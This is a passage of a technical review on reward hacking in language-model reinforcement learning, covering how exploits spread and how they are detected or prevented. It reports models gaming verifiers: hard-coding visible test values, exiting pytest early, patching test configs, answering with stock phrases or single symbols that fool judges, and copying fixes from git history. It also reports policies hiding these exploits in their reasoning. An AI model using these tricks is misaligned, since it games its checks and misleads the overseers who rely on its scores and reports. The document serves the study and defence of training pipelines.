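The habit carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. A second language model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned constants chosen to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, it flagged 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, up from 4% and 3% before any training. For Qwen3-8B, it flagged 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode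 problems, the flagged share for the three models ended between 10% and 14%.

The models used a different technique from the one they had learned. When asked for the largest proper divisor of a number, one model returned 1 for every input because both visible tests expected 1. Training on one loophole can therefore make a policy more likely to try a different kind of loophole elsewhere. The exact rates are less certain because the flagging model's agreement with human annotators ranged from moderate to substantial.

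The team tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hacks before fine-tuning | near zero | about 0.78, the highest |
| Penalising detected hacks | below 20% | recovers and keeps improving |
| Mild prompt against changing the test | below 20% | about 0.40 |
| Strict prompt against changing the test | below 20% | falls to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | almost none once the instruction is gone | drops early, then partly recovers |

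Inoculation prompting adds an instruction about the loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The model hacked in nearly every response with the instruction and almost never without it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites weaker results from other work, in which the method only partly protected against reward hacking.

The penalties reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Each of these is still more than the reward for an honest failure, so by the growth condition a penalized hack becomes less common only if the policy's average reward exceeds the hack's reward. Penalties also require detecting hacks during training. Comparing the files is enough in this environment, but few real loopholes are so easy to detect.

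Removing the hacks from the training data worked best, but it may not always be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarded every solution that hacked, and fine-tuned models on the remaining 146 without that prompt. GPT-4o then hacked more often than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates, hacked less. Half of the reasoning in the training data mentioned test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, so the models may have learned to think about the tests even though none of the solutions hacked. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini wrote its solutions without any encouragement to cheat, which may be why removing the hacks was enough there.

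### Prompts, temperature and ability

Naming a loophole in the prompt is the most direct way to make a policy more likely to try it, as the inoculation runs show. Researchers sometimes do this on purpose to study exploits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training environment with deliberately wrong tests, where the system prompt includes hints that the program can exit before the tests run or hard-code the expected outputs. A prompt can also reveal a loophole indirectly. Deng and colleagues' prompt named `run_tests()` as the evaluator without showing its code, so their policies could write their own test function.

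Forbidding a topic in the prompt can make a policy find a related exploit sooner. In another experiment by Prime Intellect, the hidden reward was for the word "silver". The 1B model began exploiting it at step 64 with no extra instruction, but at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals. A 3B model began at step 66 without the instruction and step 53 with it. Mentioning metals may have made related words more likely. When the prompt instead allowed the policy to optimise for any scoring pattern, the smaller model began exploiting the reward at step 51, but the larger one did not do so within 100 steps. With only one reported figure per condition, these differences could partly be chance. In Countdown-Code, where the prompts forbade the hack itself, hacking did fall.

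Sampling temperature determines how often a policy departs from its most probable response. At temperature T, the probability of each token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its logit. Suppose an exploit depends on a single choice between two tokens, and the policy picks the exploiting token 0.1% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.6 it does so about 0.001% of the time, and at T = 1.2 about 0.32%. A check at low temperature can therefore miss an exploit that the policy would find when trained at a higher temperature.

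Once the exploit is the most probable response, the effect of temperature reverses. The seeded 7B model in Countdown-Code hacked in 96.3% of responses when it always took the most probable token, and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. The unseeded 3B model stayed at about 60% in both settings.

The policy must also be able to carry out the exploit. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern that their biased judges rewarded. It succeeded in every trial with particular words, 98.67% with blessing phrases and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the required format. During training, the format exploit spread unusually slowly once it had begun. But it began at step 301, while self-praise on the same dataset began at step 478. In that experiment, ability seems to have affected how fast the exploit spread more than when it began.

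### Can training create an exploit the starting policy lacks?

Researchers have had a similar debate about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use more often those it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models did better when k was large. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

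Later work found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a trained version of Qwen3-14B solved more problems than the untrained model with up to 16 attempts, but fewer with 64.

If the same holds for exploits, a policy should learn only those it already writes occasionally, and a large enough sample taken before training would contain them all. An exploit that the policy writes in 0.1% of responses has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 1,024.

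The strongest counterexamples come from tasks where the starting model can't produce a whole solution but can assemble one from parts. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on single steps of a symbol-rewriting game, then trained it with GRPO on puzzles that take many steps. Some of these puzzles were too long to solve one step at a time within the output limit. The starting model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test puzzles. The trained model, which had learned to merge several steps into one, solved some of them within 16 attempts.

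A repeat of the test had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained policy solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, while the starting policy rarely solved any even with 1,024 attempts.

No success in about 33,000 attempts still allows an average success rate of up to about one in 11,000. A long training run samples millions of responses, so it may have found the solutions by chance. Abdulsalam and colleagues instead propose that training first strengthened the single steps and then combined them. This depended on the pretraining data. Far fewer merged steps emerged when the data contained as many simplifying steps but fewer of them in a row.

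Their verifier also had a loophole, since it checked the format and the final symbol but not whether each step was valid. GRPO nevertheless kept invalid steps rare. Fine-tuning on the model's own accepted answers produced many more of them, because it trained the model to copy everything in those answers, including invalid steps. GRPO also learns from rejected answers, and it discourages steps that are more common in rejected answers than in accepted ones.

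Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reconcile the two sides in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models on synthetic word problems and varied how much of the pretraining data used a second kind of setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning carried skills over to the second setting when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or none. Reinforcement learning also extended a model's abilities only when the training tasks were slightly beyond them. The model had no successes to learn from on much harder tasks, and little left to learn from familiar ones.

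This suggests two ways for a policy to learn an exploit it almost never tries at first. It may find a simple one, such as a single odd character, by chance if the run is long enough. A complex one could develop in stages, but only if its parts earn reward by themselves or are useful for honest work. If the judge in error C accepts only the complete trick, with its look-alike letters and markup, a partial version earns nothing and training does not reinforce it. But if a plain forged verdict sometimes succeeds, the policy could learn that first and add the rest later, and a sample taken before training would not show the final form. Agents can also find exploits by trying several approaches within one task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often discovered a hack only after several games and then kept using it.

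The experiments on exploits mostly fit the reweighting view. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code never learned to hack without seeded examples. Lyu and colleagues had to plant judge exploits in their policy before it learned any, but their runs lasted only 300 steps, so they don't rule out exploits that take much longer to emerge.

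## Why does an exploit that works on every task spread faster?

The starting policy's propensity to produce an exploit determines how often the verifier can reward it. What the policy learns from those rewards also depends on what the rewarded responses have in common. If the policy is rewarded for leaving a geometry problem blank, it becomes more likely to leave an algebra problem blank too, because the same parameters produce both responses. A reward for a wrong program that one task's tests fail to catch hardly changes the policy's behaviour on other tasks.

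### How rewards add up

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, described this effect for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. Each example contributes a gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move to fit that example better, and training follows the sum of the gradients. If m gradients of equal length all point the same way, their sum is m times as long as one of them. If they are perpendicular to each other, the sum is only √m times as long. The improvement from a small step is roughly proportional to the squared length of the sum, so it grows like m² for aligned gradients and like m for perpendicular ones. For 100 examples, these factors are 10,000 and 100. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines a measure of coherence based on this idea, which is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 1/m when m gradients of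 equal length are perpendicular.

In reinforcement learning, each response contributes a gradient scaled by its advantage, and when tasks share parameters, their contributions add up. In the softmax model from earlier, suppose there are N equally likely tasks and the policy has a single logit for leaving the answer blank. That logit changes in proportion to p(a − m), where a is the average acceptance over all tasks and m is again the policy's average reward. If the policy instead had a separate logit for each task, each would get only its own task's contribution, about 1/N of the total. With 1,000 tasks, blank answers would spread about a thousand times more slowly.

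An exploit of an isolated verifier mistake might work on only one task in a thousand. If the exploit has a separate logit for that task, it earns reward only there. If one logit controls the exploit on every task, the verifier accepts it only 0.1% of the time on average. Almost any policy worth training earns reward more often than that, so by the growth condition the exploit becomes rarer.

### 307 rewards against 768

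Suppose a training set has 1,000 tasks, and each step uses 32 of them with eight responses each. Over 100 steps the policy writes 25,600 responses, an average of 25.6 per task. One verifier accepts empty outputs on 60% of tasks, and the policy writes empty outputs 2% of the time. Another verifier accepts one particular error on each of 100 tasks, and the policy makes that error in 30% of its attempts at the task. For simplicity, the policy's two rates stay constant.

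| | Empty output | 100 isolated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 25,600 × 0.02 × 0.6 | 100 × 25.6 × 0.3 |
| False rewards in total | 307 | 768 |
| False rewards per behaviour | 307 | 7.7 |

Together, the isolated mistakes receive two and a half times as many false rewards as the empty output, but each receives fewer than eight. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, which used the same batch size, the patterns that policies learned to exploit had received between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. The empty output's total is within that range. The comparison is rough because those patterns were becoming more frequent while they were being rewarded. An isolated mistake that starts at 30% also needs a smaller increase to dominate its own task. But even if the policy learned all 100 mistakes perfectly, they would affect only a tenth of the tasks, whereas empty outputs can spread to all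 of them.

If every reward moves the parameters equally far, the 307 rewards for empty outputs add up to 307 units in one direction. The isolated mistakes move the parameters 7.7 units in each of 100 unrelated directions, for a combined distance of 77 units. The isolated mistakes produce more false rewards in total but move the policy only a quarter as far.

Timing widens the difference because each flawed task comes up only about once every 31 steps. If the verifier rewards an empty output on every task, the policy can earn that reward again at the next step, whichever tasks the trainer draws.

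### Competing with correct work

Correct responses can also share a direction, and exploits have to compete with them. The condition that Moya and colleagues derived for exploits to gain on correct responses accounts for this, because its direction g_X is an average over all exploiting responses to all prompts. If there are n equally common kinds of exploit, with unrelated gradients of the same length, the squared length of g_X is 1/n of what it would be with a single kind.

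Suppose the correct responses all share one direction, of the same length as each exploit's and unrelated to any of them. The condition then simplifies to

h > n / (n + 1)

where h is again the share of exploits among accepted responses. For a single exploit, this is the earlier threshold of one half, but a hundred unrelated exploits gain on correct work only if they make up more than 99% of the accepted responses. If correct work itself consists of k unrelated kinds, the threshold is n/(n + k), so a single exploit has a large advantage over correct work that differs from task to task.

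Real gradients show some of this common structure. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained models on tasks with loopholes, such as mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the problem's ID number. They calculated a compressed gradient for each response and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the gradients into two groups, without using labels for which responses were exploits. A language model then labelled the groups by reading 16 responses from each. On programming and logic tasks, the method scored about 80% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed exploits and false alarms. On mathematics, clustering the responses by their text worked less well than clustering their gradients at most stages of training. Exploits on different tasks therefore have gradients that resemble each other in ways that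 aren't fully visible in the text. But the experiment doesn't show that this resemblance makes exploits spread.

### Fixed outputs, fixed procedures and isolated mistakes

Exploits differ in how much they carry over from one task to the next.

| Grade | What stays the same across tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | the words or symbols themselves | an empty answer |
| Fixed procedure | the steps, applied to material from each prompt | copying expected values from visible tests |
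| Isolated mistake | nothing | a wrong program that passes because one test is missing |

Fixed outputs fit the pooling argument most directly. In one study Gupta and Joshi cite, empty outputs accounted for 88% of the false positives. Isolated mistakes, such as those Zhang studied, fit the argument least.

When the exploit is a fixed procedure, the policy writes different tokens for each task, so its rewards don't strengthen any one string. They can still strengthen one operation if the network uses the same parameters for it each time, which may be why Moya and colleagues' model learned to copy hints. The procedure works only where the prompt contains the material it needs and the verifier checks nothing beyond that material. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier that runs only the visible tests can reward code that does not implement the requested function.

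### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a fixed procedure in detail using SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to write a general rule as a short logic program, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier runs the rule on the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every train gets the right label. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference text because the same rule can be written in many ways.

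This verifier also accepts answers that contain no rule. The model can list the eastbound trains (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east and so on) and leave out the westbound ones. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, did this openly. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule whose conditions named individual cars, such as "car0_1", instead of a property like colour. The names and labels change from puzzle to puzzle, but the prompt always supplies them and the procedure stays the same.

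Helff and colleagues detect these answers with isomorphic perturbation testing. They make a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but the same colours and other properties, then run the model's answer on both versions. A rule about red cars works on both, but a list of train names fails on the copy because those names no longer appear in it. An answer that passes on the original but fails on the copy counts as a shortcut. The test uses only the final answer, so it also works on models whose parameters and reasoning are private. It can't detect a rule that fits the given trains by coincidence, since that rule would pass on both versions.

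The benchmark has 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the number of shortcuts at each level and the share of hard puzzles that each model solved with a real rule.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
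| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The original verifier would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77% on the hard puzzles. Across all the models in the paper, 459 of the 500 shortcuts were on medium and hard puzzles, although GPT-5 nano accounts for 368 of the 500.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but their evidence is mixed. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Among the open models, OLMo-3 32B had RLVR training and took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13. Their research group's later results, in AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, show no shortcuts for 30 of 56 model configurations, including newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 mini. The paper also reports that shortcuts increase with reasoning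 effort, based on GPT-5 mini, but on the leaderboard GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, took 4 shortcuts at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high.

A controlled training experiment gives stronger evidence that the verifier can cause the behaviour. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one for passing on the original puzzles and the other for passing on the renamed versions. With the original verifier, scores on the two versions rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the model's score out of 10 was about 3.5 points higher on the original puzzles than on the renamed ones. With the renamed verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Renaming makes the verifier reject a list of names on every puzzle, but it doesn't change whether the verifier accepts coincidental rules. The researchers ran the experiment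 only once with each verifier, so the timing of the split may not be typical.

### How a policy could learn isolated mistakes anyway

A network can memorise unrelated errors if it sees them often enough. Chatterjee trained a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits after shuffling between 25% and 100% of the labels. The network learned the correctly labelled images sooner, but after about 170 passes through the data it had fitted the wrong labels too. If memorising depends on directions that few examples share, suppressing those directions should reduce it. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) reports that later training methods did this successfully even with many wrong labels. The theory is not settled. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes Chatterjee and a co-author as calling the link between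 aligned gradients and generalisation "complicated".

Repeated passes over a small task set would have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In the example with 1,000 tasks, an isolated mistake would take about 4,000 steps, or 128 passes, to produce the 307 rewards that the empty output produces in 100 steps. With eight tasks and the same 256 responses per step, it would take 32 steps.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on as few as eight problems. On eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum training reward by step 55 and had by then gained 10.8 percentage points on a separate test. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps but gained 29.7 points. In another experiment, when the team corrupted the answer keys for up to 90% of the training problems, Llama's training reward stayed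 close to its level with correct keys, which suggests that it was fitting the wrong answers. The team attributes the difference between the model families to pretraining, so the number of passes a policy needs probably depends on the model too.

A habit that a policy learns through repetition may also stay confined to the task where it arose. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a model that attempted a single problem 1,024 times per training step. It reached its highest accuracy on that problem within 100 steps. After about 1,400 steps, its responses to the problem had become unintelligible multilingual text mixed with the correct calculation, but its responses to test problems remained normal.

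When most answer keys are correct, learning from them can hold back the isolated errors for a while. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with wrong answer keys for half of the problems. At first, the model's accuracy against the true answers rose at a similar rate on all problems, including those with wrong keys. Later it fell behind on the problems with wrong keys. Their analysis predicts that correct answers gain on wrong ones early in training as long as the share of wrong keys is below

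γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong keys, and γ measures how strongly learning carries over from the first group to the second. If G_c and G_n are equal, the limit is 50% at γ = 1 and 9% at γ = 0.1.

Flaws that look isolated can also have a common cause. If 100 test suites all omit repeated values, a policy that ignores duplicates may earn rewards on all 100 tasks. The 768 rewards in the example would strengthen one habit instead of 100 separate ones. Auditors who examine each task separately could miss the shared flaw.

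Whether a policy that learns to exploit one flaw will also exploit others depends on the model too. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report by the nonprofit EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models trained on them with reinforcement learning were very slow to learn the exploits unless the prompt asked them to look for some. EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in less than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that learning to exploit one problem does little to make Qwen exploit others, which would also explain why it learned so slowly.

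## Which input-independent exploits have policies learned in practice?

If rewards from different tasks add up as described above, policies should mostly learn exploits that look the same on every task. Most published cases fit this prediction. Policies trained against judges have learned to write stock phrases, single symbols and gibberish, and policies trained against test suites have learned to stop the tests early or change how the results are reported. Rubrics list separate criteria for each prompt, which leaves less room for a fixed output, and the exploits that policies learn against them are looser habits.

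### Judges that accept an opening phrase

Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. In that run, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge was given the question, the response and a reference answer, and output YES or NO. The training set had 30,000 questions, with four responses to each. As training went on, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy diverged rapidly from its starting point.

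The team then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen phrases of this kind made up over 99% of its output, and the judge accepted about 90% of the responses. By the growth condition, the policy would have returned to honest work only if that work had succeeded on more than 90% of the questions. The run used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, so the collapse did not depend on GRPO's comparison within groups.

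Models often begin an honest answer with a phrase like "Thought process:", so the policy probably only had to learn to stop writing sooner.

To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten such strings to a range of judges on five benchmarks. These are some of the acceptance rates on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, in per cent:

| Judge | Blank space | Full stop | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Solution" |
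|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0 | 78.6 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.8 | 19.7 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 35.9 |
| o1 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| General-Verifier | 66.8 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 55.2 | 0.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 49.4 | 4.8 | 43.4 | 38.6 | 27.0 |

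The last two are models that their developers trained specially for verification. All eight date from 2024 or 2025.

The rates depend on the string and the tasks as well as the judge. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time but "Solution" 0.1%. Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH problems but on none of the questions in a mixed-subject set. Testing a judge with one or two strings on one benchmark can therefore miss a flaw that would ruin a training run.

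### Why empty strings pass

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves, compare the reference answer with their own solution, and output YES because the two match, without properly checking the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rates, averaged over the ten strings, changed as follows.

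| Benchmark | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The first four rows support the explanation, but the last one suggests that there is also another cause. A judge that relies on its own solutions should accept fewer blank responses on problems that are harder for it. Qwen2.5-72B fit this pattern, accepting a blank space on 89.0% of the GSM8K problems and 17.9% of the harder AIME problems. Llama-3-70B did not, with rates of 88.5% on GSM8K and 95.1% on AIME.

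Using a larger model as the verifier does not by itself prevent these exploits. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest empty strings, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with GPT-4o's. The 7B and 14B models had the best balance between rejecting empty strings and agreeing with GPT-4o. The 32B and 72B models accepted more empty strings than those two.

Making the judge reason before answering and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. On the mixed-subject set, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3%, but on GSM8K it raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.8% to 87.6%. Blocking a list of known phrases wouldn't help much, because similar phrases also work. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for near neighbours of their strings. One such neighbour, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K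 problems.

### A judge trained on truncated answers

The team's remedy was to train a judge on many answers that start well and then stop. They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set for judges, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it NO. They added these examples to the original set's 160,000 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them all to produce Master-RM-7B. An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, was trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, so the two judges can be compared to see the effect of the added ones.

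| Judge | Average acceptance of the ten strings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the fall in the average came from training on ordinary judge data, although Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the collapsed run, produced the labels. The truncated answers mainly reduced the worst case, with little loss of accuracy. Agreement with human graders was 0.90 for Master-RM-7B and 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

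None of the ten test strings was in the training data, so the judge learned something general. But these rates are for strings chosen in advance, whereas a policy in training tries many others.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Fine-tuning can also make a judge easier to exploit, as it did in the experiment by Huang and colleagues mentioned earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, using 1,024 problems per step and eight responses to each. An answer matcher checked every response first, and a small judge then rechecked the ones the matcher rejected. To detect exploitation, the team had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

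The judge in the first run was an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters. For the second, the team fine-tuned that model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. Among the answers that the matcher had rejected, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning. When it accepted an answer, it was right 73% of the time, up from 68%.

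Training with the fine-tuned judge looked normal for about 450 steps. Then the reward jumped, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long runs of random characters. The same judge also failed from about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and from about step 200 on general science questions.

| Training data | Starting model | Matcher alone | Matcher and fine-tuned judge | Matcher and General-Verifier |
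|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The scores are percentages on separate tests. The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the damage by the end of training. The policy's science score finished slightly below where it started. The policy trained with the original, less accurate judge reached 57.3 on DeepscaleR and showed no sign of exploitation.

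The team then tested both small judges on 13 families of deliberately bad answers to 471 problems.

| Family | Original judge accepts | Fine-tuned judge accepts | Main exploit in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident preface ("I know the answer is correct") | 21.7% | 35.0% | no |
| Fake system message | 1.7% | 32.5% | no |
| Single symbol | 23.6% | 29.5% | yes |
| Claim to have checked the answer | 25.5% | 27.6% | no |
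| Look-alike Unicode letters | 13.8% | 24.4% | no |
| Order to ignore the instructions | 10.0% | 23.4% | no |
| Forged verdict | 5.3% | 16.1% | no |
| HTML or Markdown | 13.6% | 15.5% | no |
| Single word such as "Correct" | 9.3% | 11.5% | no |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | yes |
| Mixed languages | 4.3% | 6.8% | no |
| LaTeX notation | 1.3% | 5.9% | no |
| Repeated words | 8.5% | 5.5% | no |

The two exploits that the policy learned rank third and tenth by acceptance rate. Neither requires knowledge of the judge or its prompt, and a base model sampled with some randomness probably produces both occasionally. It is much less likely to answer a mathematics problem with a fake system message. This fits the idea that discoverability matters as well as acceptance rate. However, most of the rates are averages over several strings, and the symbol that the policy learned to use may have passed far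 more often than 29.5% of the time.

It is harder to say why the policy didn't exploit the original judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough. But the same starting model discovered the "{" exploit when trained against the fine-tuned judge, so a lack of skill can't be the whole reason. The prompts may also have mattered, because the fine-tuned judge saw the question, whereas the team normally gave untrained judges only the two answers to compare. Given how much Zhao and colleagues reduced false positives by removing the question, some of the fine-tuned judge's added weakness may have come from its prompt rather than the fine-tuning.

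Prompts might also explain a large difference between the two studies' results. Qwen2.5-72B accepted single symbols only 0.4% of the time in Huang and colleagues' tests, but it accepted punctuation marks on more than three quarters of the MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

xVerify-3B, which gives only a verdict, was hard to exploit. Most of the judges in the study write out some reasoning first. xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in any family, and in a training run of about 550 steps, its rewards never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. Huang and colleagues recommend verdict-only judges, arguing that they produce no intermediate text that a bad answer could steer. The training evidence comes from a single run, which ended about 100 steps after the point where the fine-tuned judge had failed.

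### Programs that interfere with their own tests

A test suite has to run the policy's program, which gives the program a chance to tamper with the test. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained four open models in an environment with this weakness. The policy submits a Python solution and, optionally, any other files. The verifier puts them in a folder, adds a test file and runs pytest, a common testing tool. The team looked for three exploits, following work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025).

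| Exploit | How it works | Models that favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | The program ends the test process with the code for success before a failure is recorded | Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-Coder-7B later and less often |
| Always-equal object | The program returns an object that claims to be equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected output succeeds | none |
| Patched configuration | The submission includes a settings file that pytest loads, which makes failed tests count as passed | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |

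All three can be copied unchanged from one task to the next, so they are as close to input-independent as an exploit of a test suite can be.

Training lasted 500 steps on 1,461 difficult programming problems. In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits, and its five versions ranged from asking the policy to use them to forbidding their use. In all four models the pass rate rose, while the rate under a stricter check stayed near zero. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it. The problems were hard enough that honest attempts received almost no reward, so by the growth condition almost any working exploit would have spread.

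In the other runs, the prompt didn't mention exploits. Instead, the models were trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment before reinforcement learning began. All four still learned to cheat. Each model had the same three loopholes available, so the choice between them must have come from the policies. Hu and colleagues don't explain the preferences. No model favoured the always-equal object, possibly because it needs a small class of its own, while an early exit can take a single line.

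The policies' reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating. The two Qwen models concealed the exploit or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and Llama and Gemma did so in nearly all cases. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as an exploit if its code contained one of the three tricks, passed pytest and failed the stricter check. That check calls the function directly in a separate process and compares its output as text. It still missed some cheating, because the Qwen models passed it mainly by hard-coding the expected outputs.

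The exploits also spread from one model to another through shared code. Hu and colleagues gave other models five passing submissions from a trained policy as reference examples for new tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro used an exploit in 73.0% of its submissions when the examples came from the policy that patched the configuration, and in 28.0% when they came from one that exited early. GPT-5.5's rate stayed near zero with both sets of examples. The team points out that a configuration file looks like reusable test setup, whereas a bare exit command looks out of place.

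The models had learned about the exploits in advance, so these runs show which of several known exploits a policy tends to use. They provide little evidence about how often it would have found one without help.

### Answers left in the environment

Larger programming tasks have another weakness. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build these tasks from a public software project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug. They give the agent a description of the bug and run hidden tests on its repair. If the project's later history is still in the folder, that history contains the fix.

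*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents for several kinds of task, describes models that recovered fixes from the Git history or from leftover copies of the code. For a bug in Django, a web framework, the model displayed the later fix with `git show` and then changed the function to match. On another task, it copied the missing code from a build folder. The developers removed the history, the build files and the duplicate copies.

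The resulting repair may be correct. It is a false positive only if the designer wanted the policy to work out the repair for itself. The policy can use the same procedure on every project that still contains its answer, so the acceptance rate depends on how the developers prepared the projects. One careless step in an automated pipeline can leave the answer in thousands of tasks.

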